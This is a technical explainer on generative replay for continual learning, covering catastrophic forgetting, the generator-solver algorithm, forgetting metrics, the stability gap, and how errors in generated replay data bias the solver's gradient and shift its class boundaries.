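# Why generative replay forgets: the gap between generated and real training data in continual learning

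## What generative replay is and what it tries to replace

Generative replay is a method for continual learning, the branch of machine learning that trains one model on a sequence of tasks without free access to the data of earlier tasks. Training a neural network on a later task usually causes a sharp loss of performance on the earlier ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Generative replay tries to prevent this without keeping the old data. A second network, a generative model, learns to produce examples that resemble the old data, and training on a new task mixes these examples with the new ones.

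### Forgetting in a digit classifier

MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits, illustrates the problem. Suppose a classifier with ten outputs, one per digit, trains on the digits 0 to 4 and then on 5 to 9. No image in the second phase is labelled 0 to 4, so the quickest way to reduce the loss (a measure of how wrong the outputs are) is to stop predicting those digits altogether, and the loss doesn't penalize this. After training, the network classifies a 7 correctly but labels a 3 as an 8 or a 5.

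This is class-incremental learning, in which each task adds new classes and the model must tell all classes apart without being told which task an image comes from. Lacking that information makes the problem much harder. In *Three types of incremental learning*, van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022) split MNIST into five tasks of two digits each and trained a network on one after another, without any method to prevent forgetting. The network scored 84.32% when it was told the task and only had to choose between two digits, but 19.89% when it had to choose among all ten. The lower score is almost exactly what it would get if it knew only the last two digits. The same network scored 98.17% when trained on all ten digits at once, so the low score wasn't due to a lack of capacity.

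In 1986, Hinton and colleagues speculated that the many small parameter changes made for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on old tasks (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024, *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*). McCloskey and Cohen in 1989, and Ratcliff in 1990, showed that these changes do not cancel out, even after a little training on the new data.

### Joint training, stored examples and their limits

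The obvious remedy for forgetting is joint training, or training on the real data of all tasks together. Its accuracy is the usual upper reference, but the computation it needs grows with every task. Even so, practitioners in industry tend to retrain whole networks periodically from scratch on all the data, according to a 2024 review by van de Ven and colleagues. A version that needs less computation keeps a small buffer of real examples from each class and mixes them into later training.

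One could also try to protect the network instead of the data. Weight consolidation puts a penalty on changing parameters that mattered for earlier tasks. In the ten-digit test of van de Ven and colleagues, its best-known form scored 20.64%, less than a point above doing nothing. Their suggested reason is that a network can learn to separate 2 from 3 while preserving its ability to separate 0 from 1, and still never have had any occasion to separate 1 from 2. For that, training has to contain both classes at the same time. (The alternative they allow is to keep a separate template or model for each class and compare them at test time.)

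So something has to represent the old classes, but privacy or memory limits can rule out storing real examples. *Class Impression for Data-free Incremental Learning* (Ayromlou et al., 2022) synthesises images of old classes, aiming to meet privacy requirements on storing medical data. *Marginal Replay vs Conditional Replay for Continual Learning* (Lesort, Gepperth and colleagues, 2018) describes storing every sample from every earlier task as unfeasible for robots and embedded devices. A generator stays the same size however many samples it produces, which *When Generative Replay Meets Evolving Deepfakes* (2025) cites as an advantage for detecting forged faces.

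The memory argument depends on scale, though. The generator that van de Ven and colleagues used for MNIST has roughly a million parameters, or about 4 megabytes at four bytes each. This is much smaller than the full set of 60,000 training images, which takes up about 47 megabytes uncompressed, but a buffer of 100 images per digit needs less than 1 megabyte. For small images and few classes, a modest buffer takes less memory than a generator, so the case for a generator has to rest on privacy or on much larger collections.

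### The algorithm

*Continual Learning with Deep Generative Replay* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2017) gave the method its standard form. It pairs a generator with a solver, the network that performs the task (here the digit classifier). The procedure for the two-task example is as follows.

1. Train the solver to classify the digits 0 to 4, and train the generator to produce images like them. Then discard the real images.
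2. When the digits 5 to 9 arrive, keep a frozen copy of both networks. Sample images of old digits from the frozen generator.
3. Run each sampled image through the frozen solver and take its output as the label.
4. Mix these generated pairs with the real pairs of the new task, giving the real ones a share *r* and the generated ones 1 − *r*.
5. Train the solver on the mix, and train the generator on the images in the mix. The updated pair supplies the frozen copies for the next task.

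In the last step the generator takes its own earlier output as a substitute for the old data, so it can forget too.

Shin and colleagues write down two losses for the solver on task *i*. The one that training minimises is

$$L_{\text{train}}(\theta_i) = r\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_i}\big[L(S(x;\theta_i),\,y)\big] + (1-r)\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim G_{i-1}}\big[L(S(x';\theta_i),\,S(x';\theta_{i-1}))\big]$$

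and the one that measures success on the original tasks is

$$L_{\text{test}}(\theta_i) = r\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_i}\big[L(S(x;\theta_i),\,y)\big] + (1-r)\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{past}}}\big[L(S(x;\theta_i),\,y)\big]$$

$\theta_i$ are the solver's parameters during task *i*, and $\theta_{i-1}$ are the frozen parameters from the previous task. $S(x;\theta)$ is the solver's output for input *x*, and *y* is the true label. The loss *L* compares an output with a target. For a classifier, it is normally the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct class when there is only one. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over samples from the distribution written beneath it. $D_i$ is the real data of the current task, $D_{\text{past}}$ is the real data of all earlier tasks, and $G_{i-1}$ is the frozen generator, whose samples are written $x'$. The second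 term drops out on the first task because there is nothing to replay.

The first terms are identical. The second terms differ because generative replay uses generated inputs instead of real ones and the frozen solver's outputs instead of true labels. If both substitutions were exact, the two losses would be equal and generative replay would be equivalent to joint training. The learner can't check whether the substitutions are exact, because computing the joint-training loss requires $D_{\text{past}}$, which it no longer has. Training can drive the replay loss close to zero while the joint-training loss rises.

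The share *r* is the weight given to the new task. Van de Ven and colleagues set it to 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of tasks so far. Generated data then gets half the weight on the second task and nine tenths on the tenth, so any flaw in it matters more as the sequence gets longer.

Lesort and colleagues compare the procedure above with a conditional generator, which takes a class as input and produces an image of it. The requested class serves as the label, so an old classifier's mistakes don't enter the training data. A conditional generator can also supply equal numbers of every class. An unconditional one reproduces the class proportions of its last training set, so it produces fewer and fewer samples of the oldest classes unless the total number of generated samples rises with each task. In their experiments, the unconditional generator did slightly better when it could produce that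 many samples, but the conditional one did better with a tenth as many.

### Where the replayed data comes from

The idea behind generative replay dates back to 1995, when Robins proposed pseudorehearsal. This method feeds random patterns to the trained network, records its outputs, and mixes these input-output pairs into the training on new material. It needs neither stored data nor a second network, and it works reasonably well for simple problems but not for images. When Shin and colleagues replayed Gaussian noise with the old solver's outputs on the five-task version of MNIST, the network still forgot the earlier digits. A plausible explanation is that random pixels look nothing like handwriting, so fixing the network's output on noise hardly constrains its output on a handwritten 3. Generative replay uses a generative model to produce inputs closer to the real data. The two methods are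 similar enough that *Continual Learning for non-stationary regression via Memory-Efficient Replay* (2026) treats their names as synonyms.

Van de Ven and colleagues used a variational autoencoder (VAE) as their generator. Its encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, and its decoder rebuilds the image from that list. Feeding random numbers to the decoder produces new images. Shin and colleagues used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator turns random numbers into images and a second network learns to tell them from real ones, each training against the other. Later work used diffusion models, which are trained by adding noise to real images in many small steps and teaching a network to predict the noise. Sampling starts from pure noise and removes it step by step. Deep Diffusion-based Generative Replay, which *GUIDE* (2024) takes as a starting point,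 also uses the classifier from previous tasks to get better replay samples. All of these generators train on the task data and need updating when new tasks arrive. *Class-Prototype Conditional Diffusion Model with Gradient Projection for Continual Learning* (Doan et al., 2023) observes that all of them also forget.

Using a frozen text-to-image model, such as Stable Diffusion, avoids updating the generator. The model has already learned from a huge collection of captioned pictures to remove noise guided by a text prompt. In *Breaking the Synthetic-Real Domain Shortcut* (2026), a vision-language model describes each real image (category, colour, pose, background, action), and the learner stores the descriptions and later generates images from them. *DR.WILSS* (2026), which labels images pixel by pixel instead of classifying them whole, also stores only captions, but it fine-tunes small add-on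 modules inside the image generator to bring its output closer to the training data.

Inversion produces replay images without a generator. It starts from random noise, holds the trained classifier fixed, and adjusts the pixels until the classifier assigns the desired class. DeepInversion, the method of *Dreaming to Distill* (2019), produces 250 images per old class this way and labels each with the classifier's probabilities for all classes. *Always Be Dreaming* (2021) studied inversion on a standard class-incremental benchmark, and *Model Inversion with Layer-Specific Modeling and Alignment for Data-Free Continual Learning* (2025) applied it to CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text.

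### Measuring accuracy and forgetting

The usual definitions come from Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*. Let $a_{k,j}$ be the accuracy on the test images of task *j* after training on tasks 1 to *k*. Average accuracy is the mean over all tasks so far, and forgetting of task *j* is the drop from the best accuracy the model ever had on it:

$$A_k = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} a_{k,j} \qquad\qquad f_j^k = \max_{l<k} a_{l,j} - a_{k,j}$$

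The forgetting score $F_k$ is the average of $f_j^k$ over the earlier tasks. If accuracy on task 1 is 0.7, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 after each of four tasks, forgetting on task 1 is 0.3, the drop from 0.8 to 0.5. An older measure is the drop from the accuracy right after learning the task, 0.7, which gives 0.2 and leaves out the later rise to 0.8.

Neither average accuracy nor forgetting is enough alone. Suppose the digit classifier scores 99% on 0 to 4, then trains on 5 to 9 and ends with 0% on the old digits and 99% on the new. Its average accuracy is 49.5% and its forgetting is 99 points. A network whose parameters never changed after the first task would also average 49.5%, but with no forgetting. Chaudhry and colleagues therefore add a third measure, intransigence, the shortfall on the newest task compared with a jointly trained model. In class-incremental learning, accuracy on 0 to 4 can fall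 somewhat even for a model that trains on everything, because ten digits offer more chances for confusion than five. So comparing a model with a jointly trained one is often more informative than comparing it with its own earlier accuracy.

Many papers instead report average incremental accuracy, the mean of $A_1, A_2, \dots$ over the whole sequence. This gives much higher figures because it includes the early stages. Over ten tasks of equal size, a classifier that gets the newest task entirely right and every earlier task wrong has a final accuracy of 10% but an average incremental accuracy of about 29%. On CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in 100 classes, *Breaking the Synthetic-Real Domain Shortcut* reports an average incremental accuracy of 24.72% for plain sequential training over ten tasks. Van de Ven and colleagues report a final accuracy of 7.71% with a different network.

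Their final accuracies, with CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks of ten classes, are these:

| Training method | MNIST, five tasks | CIFAR-100, ten tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New data only | 19.89% | 7.71% |
| Deep generative replay | 90.35% | 9.67% |
| 100 stored real images per class | 88.79% | 37.57% |
| Joint training | 98.17% | 49.78% |

The generator did slightly better than the buffer of stored images on digits, but on photographs it scored only two percentage points higher than no replay. The generator and buffer runs used the same classifier architecture, number of replayed samples per training step and weighting of old against new data, so the 28-point difference between them on CIFAR-100 comes from the replayed images and their labels.

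## Why a perfect generator would match joint training

Shin and colleagues claim that the quality of the generator is the only limit on the solver's accuracy. The algebra supports most of this claim. But matching joint training also requires conditions that a generator can't meet on its own, such as correct labels and an optimiser that works when starting from old weights.

### From the replay loss to the joint loss

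Suppose joint training on tasks 1 to *i* draws a share $\pi_k$ of its examples from task *k*. Its loss, with the newest task split off from the rest, is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_{k=1}^{i} \pi_k\,\mathbb{E}_{D_k}\big[L(S(x;\theta),y)\big] = \pi_i\,\mathbb{E}_{D_i}\big[L(S(x;\theta),y)\big] + (1-\pi_i)\,\mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{past}}}\big[L(S(x;\theta),y)\big]$$

where $D_{\text{past}}$ mixes the old tasks in the same proportions as joint training does. The replay loss has the same form. It turns into $J$ if the replayed inputs and labels are exact and the new task's share *r* equals $\pi_i$.

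The two losses then agree for every value of $\theta$, and so do their gradients. An optimiser that starts from the same weights and receives the same batches therefore takes the same steps. Joint training normally starts from random weights, but replay starts from the old solver's weights. Replay with a perfect generator therefore matches the steps of incremental joint training, which keeps the network and adds each new task's data to the old data.

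### Labels and class proportions

Let $p(c\,|\,x)$ be the real probability that input *x* belongs to class *c*, and $q(c\,|\,x)$ the old solver's estimate of it. The average cross-entropy at *x* is smallest when the new solver outputs *p* if the targets are true labels, or *q* if they are the old solver's outputs. So even with perfect inputs, replay trains the new solver to copy the old one, including its mistakes. For example, if the old solver classifies an untidy 3 as a 5, that image is labelled 5 when it is replayed.

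On easy data, training on generated samples instead of real ones lowers accuracy only slightly. Shin and colleagues trained five MNIST solvers in a row, the first on real digits and each later one from scratch on its predecessor's generated digits and labels. Accuracy fell from 98.81% for the first solver to 98.56% for the fifth.

The proportions matter because cross-entropy trains a solver to account for how common each class is. Suppose the digits arrive in pairs, with 8 and 9 last. Joint training gives each digit a tenth of the examples. If replay sets *r* to one half, each new digit gets 25% and each old digit 6.25%, which shifts the odds on an ambiguous image fourfold towards the new digit. If a solver trained on balanced data would give an image a 60% probability of being a 4 and 40% of being a 9, the solver trained with replay gives the 4 only 27%. A generator that produces too few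 4s also lowers the probability the solver gives to 4.

### Exact replay and noise replay

Shin and colleagues used exact replay to represent a perfect generator. Exact replay uses the real old images but still labels them with the old solver, so comparing it with generative replay measures only the performance lost by using generated images.

For digits, replaying generated data instead of real data reduced accuracy only slightly. The authors trained one solver on MNIST and then on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and another in the opposite order. In both orders, generative replay preserved the first task about as well as exact replay. It also came close to exact replay when MNIST arrived two digits at a time. When SVHN's classes arrived the same way, the authors observed some loss of accuracy and attributed the method's weakness to its dependence on the generator.

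Noise replay, which had failed on the digit pairs, also failed on a sequence of tasks that each shuffled the pixels of every MNIST image in a different fixed order. Generative replay kept almost full accuracy on these tasks. Shin and colleagues say noise replay preserves the old distribution of labels but not of inputs. It may not preserve the label distribution either, since a network's predictions on random pixels need not be spread evenly over the old digits.

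None of these runs replayed real images with their true labels. The experiments show that the generated digits were good enough, but they don't measure how much the old solver's labels reduced accuracy.

### How many real samples are enough

The derivation uses averages over whole distributions, but training uses a finite number of samples. *Replay Can Provably Increase Forgetting* (Mahdaviyeh, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) proves that adding real examples to the replay set can increase forgetting, even in linear regression without noise, with tasks that share a perfect solution.

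A small case shows how. In linear regression the output is the dot product of the weights with the input, and gradient descent from the current weights ends at the nearest weights that fit the training data. Take three inputs of length one:

$$x_1=(1,0,0),\qquad x_2=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt3}(1,1,1),\qquad x_3=(0,1,0)$$

The first task contains $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the second contains only $x_3$. Suppose that after the first task the weights differ from the true ones by (0, 1, −1). The error on $x_1$ and $x_2$ is then zero.

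- Without replay, training on $x_3$ changes the difference to (0, 0, −1). The squared error is 0 on $x_1$ and 1/3 on $x_2$.
- With $x_2$ replayed, the difference becomes (½, 0, −½). The squared error is 1/4 on $x_1$ and 0 on $x_2$.

Replay has moved the error from one old example to another. This is a small gain if $x_1$ occurs in only one earlier task, but the total error rises if $x_1$ occurs in two or more. The worst-case proof uses a long sequence of tasks in which $x_1$ occurs in every task but the last. Without replay, average forgetting shrinks towards zero as the sequence grows, but replaying one badly chosen example keeps it at a constant level.

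Mahdaviyeh and colleagues also construct pairs of tasks for which replaying randomly chosen examples increases forgetting on average, even when the number of examples grows in proportion to the input dimension. Replaying enough examples to span the old task removes forgetting altogether; in the small case above, that means replaying both $x_1$ and $x_2$. Replay is also harmless if there was no forgetting without it, or, on average over possible true solutions, if the two tasks are sufficiently different in a geometric sense. These results concern specially built tasks, but Mahdaviyeh and colleagues also found an MNIST sequence in which replay could increase forgetting.

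Ding, Xu and Ji (2026), in *Provable Effects of Data Replay in Continual Learning*, go further and let the learner keep every old training example. In their model each input has two parts: a signal that determines the label, and random noise. A network with one hidden layer can fit its training examples by learning the signal or by memorising the noise in each one. Which of the two dominates for task *k*, after training up to task *m*, depends on a ratio of the form

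$$\frac{\sum_{p=1}^{m} \alpha_p^3\,A_{p,k}}{(\sigma\sqrt{d})^3}$$

where $\alpha_p$ is the strength of task *p*'s signal, $A_{p,k}$ is the similarity between the signals of tasks *p* and *k*, $\sigma$ is the noise level and *d* is the input dimension. Under certain conditions on this ratio, the network classifies task *k* almost perfectly after learning it and then falls to near chance after later tasks, although it still trains on all of task *k*'s examples. Under others, later tasks with similar signals rescue a task that the network had failed to learn. The theory favours putting tasks with strong signals early.

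In a simulation with weak signals and almost unrelated tasks, the network learned the first of three tasks and then forgot it. Making the tasks more similar reduced the forgetting.

This is consistent with the equivalence argument. Ding and colleagues replay a fixed training set, and a network can memorise its noise. A generator that had captured the true distribution would instead produce samples with fresh noise each time. A real generator learns from the same finite set, so it may not have that advantage.

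### Task confusion

Exact replay puts old and new classes in the same training batch. Khademi Nori and Kim (2024), in *Task Confusion and Catastrophic Forgetting in Class-Incremental Learning*, try to formalise why this matters. They treat a classifier with *N* classes as a collection of two-class classifiers, one per pair of classes, and arrange their losses in a matrix. If the first task contains cats and dogs and the second rabbits and ducks, the matrix looks like this:

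| | Cat | Dog | Rabbit | Duck |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cat | – | task 1 | between tasks | between tasks |
| Dog | task 1 | – | between tasks | between tasks |
| Rabbit | between tasks | between tasks | – | task 2 |
| Duck | between tasks | between tasks | task 2 | – |

They define forgetting as a rise in the cat–dog loss after training on rabbits and ducks. Task confusion is a failure to separate cats from rabbits, which, like the digits 1 and 2 in van de Ven and colleagues' example, never appeared together in training. The network can't have forgotten that distinction, because it never learned it. Their Infeasibility Theorem states that if the within-task losses and the total loss have different minimisers, a classifier that minimises only the within-task losses is not optimal.

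The distinction is useful, but the theorem has a problem. Write $\ell_k$ for the part of the total loss that comes from examples of class *k*. By their definition, the loss for a pair is $(\ell_k+\ell_l)/(N-1)$. For the four animals, the two within-task losses then add up to

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(\ell_{\text{cat}}+\ell_{\text{dog}})+\tfrac{1}{3}(\ell_{\text{rabbit}}+\ell_{\text{duck}})$$

which is exactly a third of the total loss. The two have the same minimisers, so the theorem's condition can't hold when all tasks have the same number of classes.

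The intended point needs a different pair loss, one that measures only how well the network chooses between the two classes. Suppose a picture of a cat gets a score of 5 for cat, 1 for dog and 9 for rabbit. The network separates cats from dogs correctly but still answers "rabbit". Pair losses defined this way no longer add up to the total loss, so the proof would have to change, but task confusion does occur.

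Their experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, are consistent with this. Weight consolidation reduced forgetting when the network was told the task, but left task confusion unchanged when it wasn't. Khademi Nori and Kim hypothesise that methods which prevent only forgetting can't exceed an accuracy of 100/*T* per cent over *T* tasks, or 20% for five. This limit isn't strict. Van de Ven and colleagues' 20.64% for weight consolidation on MNIST is slightly above it, and Khademi Nori and Kim cite larger exceptions.

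Generative replay can reduce both problems because it trains on all pairs of classes at once. Khademi Nori and Kim state in a corollary that it can achieve optimal class-incremental learning if and only if the generator's joint density of inputs and labels, $\hat p(x,y)$, equals the real one, $p(x,y)$. In their runs, deep generative replay again did well on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 it scored 18.13%, compared with 82.07% for joint training and 18.74% for a network without replay.

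### Does the generator have to be perfect?

The "if" in the corollary follows from the derivation above, given the other conditions. The "only if" is false, as a case with one measurement per example shows. Suppose the old class's values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the new class's between 1 and 2, so the best decision threshold is 1. The generator's values for the old class could also run from 0 to 1 but cluster around 0.5, with a triangular density. The generated values would then have a standard deviation of 0.20, compared with 0.29 for the real ones, so the two distributions clearly differ.

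Any threshold below 1 still misclassifies some generated values, and any threshold above 1 misclassifies some real values of the new class. With unlimited samples, a solver that minimises its errors therefore puts the threshold at exactly 1, as joint training would, even though the generator's density is wrong.

The wrong density makes learning less efficient. The largest of 100 real values from the old class is about 0.01 below 1 on average, but the largest of 100 generated values is about 0.06 below, which leaves a wider gap where the threshold can be misplaced.

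If the classes overlap, the best threshold is where their densities, weighted by the classes' shares, cross. The generated density then has to cross the new class's density at the same point, which is a much weaker requirement than matching the real density everywhere. The generated and real densities must be identical only if the replay loss has to equal the joint loss for every solver and every loss function. Imperfect generators can therefore work, and some do. In *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), a small language model retained a sequence of simple tasks, such as adding and sorting digits, by replaying only text it had generated itself.

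How much the density matters also depends on the solver's capacity. A solver flexible enough to fit every region of the input space separately needs some samples in each, but needs them in the right proportions only where classes overlap. A small solver has to trade regions off against each other and fits those with the most samples best, so a generator that produces too many tidy digits reduces its accuracy on untidy ones. The equivalence doesn't depend on capacity, because with a perfect generator and correct labels, even a small solver would have the same loss function as in joint training, including any compromise between old and new tasks.

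### The stability gap

The remaining condition concerns the path from the old weights to the new solution. Researchers usually test a continual learner only at the end of each task, but De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, tested after every update. They found that accuracy on old tasks dropped sharply at the start of a new task, then partly or fully recovered. They named this the stability gap.

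Forgetting grows with the difference between tasks. In one experiment, the learner stored 1,000 real examples and trained on three versions of MNIST, each rotated further than the last. Increasing the rotation between tasks from 10 to 80 degrees lowered final average accuracy by 6.6 percentage points. The lowest accuracy reached on each earlier task during training, averaged over those tasks, fell from 94.3% to 69.2%.

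De Lange and colleagues explain the drop by splitting the gradient in two:

$$\nabla L = \alpha\,\nabla L_{\text{new}} + (1-\alpha)\,\nabla L_{\text{old}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the weight on the new task. At the moment of the switch, the network has just finished minimising the old loss, so $\nabla L_{\text{old}}$ is close to zero, while $\nabla L_{\text{new}}$ is large. The first updates therefore follow the new task almost alone. Once they have damaged the old task, its gradient grows and the network relearns it.

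This explanation holds even if the replayed data is good. Minimising the sum of the old and new losses allows one to rise as long as the other falls further. If the old loss rises from 0.1 to 2 while the new loss falls from 8 to 2, the sum falls from 8.1 to 4, which is good progress for the optimiser.

Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven (2023), in *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning*, tested this directly by comparing replay from a buffer of 100 real examples per class with replay of all the old data. The figures below are the lowest accuracy on each earlier task during training, averaged over those tasks, and the final average accuracy.

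| Benchmark | Buffer: lowest | Buffer: final | All old data: lowest | All old data: final |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rotated MNIST, three tasks | 83.1% | 91.9% | 86.7% | 97.5% |
| CIFAR-100, same 20 broad categories in each of five tasks | 33.2% | 48.6% | 42.9% | 52.4% |
| CIFAR-100, ten new classes in each of ten tasks | 12.4% | 22.8% | 22.5% | 32.2% |
| Mini-ImageNet, five new classes in each of 20 tasks | 8.6% | 16.9% | 16.5% | 28.1% |

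Full replay raised both the final average accuracy and the lowest accuracy in every case, but the two still differed by roughly 10 points. Part of this gap arises because the final average includes the newest task and the lowest figure doesn't. But the accuracy curves also show sharp drops right after the task switches. Hess and colleagues saw no clear gap on the photographic benchmarks when they used smaller learning rates and a single pass over the data, so its size depends on how the model is trained.

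Accuracy can drop between tasks even when the tasks don't differ. Kamath, Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues (2024), in *The Expanding Scope of the Stability Gap*, trained a network on a random half of CIFAR-100 and then on the whole set. Its test accuracy fell from 65% to 38% before recovering. When the second phase used only the other half, without the old images, accuracy fell to 20%. *Chunking* (2023) also reports such drops between batches of data from a single distribution.

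There is often a path through weight space with lower loss than the one the optimiser takes. Kamath and colleagues took the weights before and after the second phase and tested networks along the straight line between them. The loss stayed low along the whole line, but the optimiser's path had passed through a region of high loss. Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven (2026), in *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, found more mixed results for agents that learn by trial and error to balance a pole. All four algorithms showed the stability gap despite continued training on every earlier task. Along the straight line, performance held up for two of them but dropped for the other two.

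Changing the optimiser has had modest success so far. Hess and colleagues tried gradient projection, which removes the part of an update that points against the old tasks' gradients. One version slightly improved results on rotated MNIST but cut the final accuracy of full replay on Mini-ImageNet from 28.1% to 3.3%, and a version that needed less computation had almost no effect. *Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training* (2025) reports consistently smaller stability gaps from adjusting the gain of the network's units during training, though the benefit was smaller than earlier researchers had hoped.

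A drop in old-task accuracy just after a task switch is therefore weak evidence against the generator. A fair test compares old-task accuracy after training has settled with that of a run that starts from the same old-task weights but replays real images.

Starting from old weights can also make the new task harder to learn. *Forget Forgetting* (2025) finds that a large memory of real examples greatly reduces forgetting but also makes the network reuse its existing units and learn less from new data. A perfect generator would presumably have the same drawback.

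## How a mismatch becomes lost accuracy

The mismatch is the difference between a generator's labeled samples and the real old data. Its overall size poorly predicts how much accuracy the solver loses, because a modest error beside a boundary between classes can double the solver's error rate, while an error far from any boundary barely affects accuracy.

### Four kinds of error

Suppose a generator has to replay the digits 0 to 4 while the solver learns 5 to 9. Its output can be wrong in four ways:

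- It misses regions of the old data, for example by never producing a 4 with a closed top. Researchers call a cluster of similar examples a mode, and use "mode collapse" for a generator that covers only a few of them.
- It distorts the inputs. The strokes are blurred, or the shape is halfway between a 0 and a 2.
- The labels are wrong, either because the frozen solver misreads a good image or because a conditional generator produces a 3 when the request was for a 2.
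- The class proportions are wrong. Every image and label may be correct, but half of the images are 1s.

Wrong labels do less widespread damage than the other errors. The frozen solver has never trained on 5 to 9, so its mistakes mostly confuse old digits with one another. With plenty of samples, these mistakes also do harm only if they are lopsided. Suppose one in five 3s is randomly mislabeled as a 2, and one in five 2s as a 3. An image with probability *p* of being a 3 then has the label 3 with probability 0.8*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*). This is above one half exactly when *p* is, so the boundary between 2s and 3s stays where it was. If only the 3s are mislabeled, the probability is 0.8*p*, and the new solver classifies an image as a 3 only when *p* is above 0.625.

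### Which generators make which errors

GANs tend to miss regions of the data and get the class proportions wrong. A GAN's generator trains only to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real, and a few convincing kinds of 7 may achieve that as well as many. A VAE trains to reconstruct every training image, so leaving out a kind of 7 increases its loss. But when the compressed code doesn't fully determine the image, the decoder produces roughly an average of the possible images, which looks blurred.

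*An empirical comparison of generators in replay-based continual learning* (Dzemidovich and Gepperth, 2022) tested both on MNIST, along with a Wasserstein GAN, a variant trained with a different measure of the distance between real and generated data. The accuracies below were measured after the second task and averaged over ten runs.

| Generator | 0–4, then 5–9: old digits | 0–4, then 5–9: all digits | 0–8, then 9: old digits | 0–8, then 9: all digits |
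| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VAE | 93.5% | 95.3% | 92.8% | 93.3% |
| GAN | 36.7% | 66.5% | 0% | 10.1% |
| Wasserstein GAN | 89.8% | 93.7% | 65.7% | 69.2% |

The GAN produced some old digits far more often than others, which the authors interpret as mode collapse. The VAE's digits were less sharp, but this didn't seem to reduce accuracy, perhaps because a blurred 3 still looks more like a 3 than like any other digit. The Wasserstein GAN recovered most of the lost accuracy on the first sequence, but took at least five times as long to train.

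This ranking is for untuned generators. Dzemidovich and Gepperth kept the architectures fixed because tuning them would need data from future tasks. Lesort and colleagues found that an ordinary GAN outperformed a Wasserstein GAN, and attributed this to its more stable training. So the type of generator makes some errors more likely, but training details also matter a lot.

Aljundi, Caccia and colleagues (2019) point out in *Online Continual Learning with Maximally Interfered Retrieval* that VAEs also produce images that mix categories. They added a penalty that steers replay towards images the old classifier labels confidently. For harder data such as CIFAR-10, they considered training generators continually an open problem and stored compressed real images instead.

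Diffusion models produce sharper images, but they can generate classes in badly wrong proportions when they train on one group of classes after another. *Trajectory Replay* (2026) uses a fixed classifier to count the generated images in each class, then measures the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the real proportions, which is zero for a perfect match. Ordinary diffusion replay scored 3.68 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, and 0.59 on CIFAR-10. If ten classes were equally common in the real data, a generator would score about 3.7 if eight of them each made up only 0.07% of its output, and about 0.59 if those eight each made up 3.5%. Classifier errors may account for some of the Fashion-MNIST score, since the generated images were also very poor.

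A conditional generator avoids this problem. Its samples can still be distorted or lack variety, and the severity can differ between classes. *Beyond Real Data* (2025) trained a class-conditional diffusion model on CIFAR-10 and found that it captured some classes better than others. An average quality score can therefore hide one old class that the generator reproduces badly.

### A biased gradient

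The mismatch affects training through the gradient. Take the replay loss and the loss on real data that Shin and colleagues defined, and subtract one gradient from the other. The terms for the new task are identical and cancel, which leaves a bias of

$$b(\theta)=\nabla L_{\text{train}}(\theta)-\nabla L_{\text{test}}(\theta)=(1-r)\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{gen}}\big[\nabla \ell(\theta)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{past}}\big[\nabla \ell(\theta)\big]\Big)$$

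Here $\ell(\theta)$ is the loss on one example, $\mathbb{E}_{\text{gen}}$ is the average over generated inputs with their replay labels, and $\mathbb{E}_{\text{past}}$ is the average over real old examples with their true labels. Replaying more samples gives a less noisy estimate of the average over generated data, but doesn't bring that average closer to the one over real data.

Splitting the bias by class separates wrong proportions from the other errors:

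$$b(\theta)=(1-r)\sum_{c}\Big[(\hat w_c-w_c)\,g_c+\hat w_c\,(\hat g_c-g_c)\Big]$$

where $w_c$ is the share of class *c* in the real old data and $\hat w_c$ its share among the replayed labels. The mean gradient on real examples of the class is $g_c$, and on replayed samples with that label it is $\hat g_c$. The first term is zero if the proportions are right. The second combines missing regions, distorted inputs and wrong labels, which can add up or partly cancel.

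Once replay training has converged, the replay gradient is zero, so the gradient on real data is $-b$, where $b$ is the bias in the replay gradient. If the learner had the real old examples, training on them would still move the parameters. For a small bias, the parameters differ from the joint optimum by about $-H^{-1}b$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the joint loss at that optimum. This raises the joint loss by about $\tfrac12 b^{\top}H^{-1}b$, so halving the bias cuts the increase to about a quarter.

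A model can forget old tasks substantially before its average loss over all tasks changes much. At the joint optimum, the gradients of the old and new losses usually point in opposite directions and cancel. A small parameter change that favours the new task then raises the old loss in proportion to its size, and lowers the new loss by almost the same amount.

### The boundary between an old class and a new one

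In a simple example, each input is a single measurement and the two classes are equally common. Values in the old class are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and values in the new class are normally distributed with mean 3 and the same standard deviation. The two densities cross at 1.5, so joint training puts the boundary there, and 6.7% of each class falls on the wrong side.

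Now suppose the generator learns the right mean for the old class but a standard deviation of 0.5. It produces typical examples and too few unusual ones, a mild case of missing regions. The generated density and the new class's density are equal where

$$\ln 2-2x^2=-\tfrac12(x-3)^2$$

This has two solutions, 1.11 and −3.11, and the solver assigns everything between them to the old class. The real old-class error is then about 13.4%, twice what it was with joint training. Nearly all of this error comes from real old values above 1.11, since only 0.1% of them lie below −3.11.

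The old class's error on the generated values is only 1.3%, so without real old data, the learner would appear to still classify the old class almost perfectly. The average error over both classes rises only from 6.7% to 8.2% because the new class's error falls from 6.7% to 3.0%.

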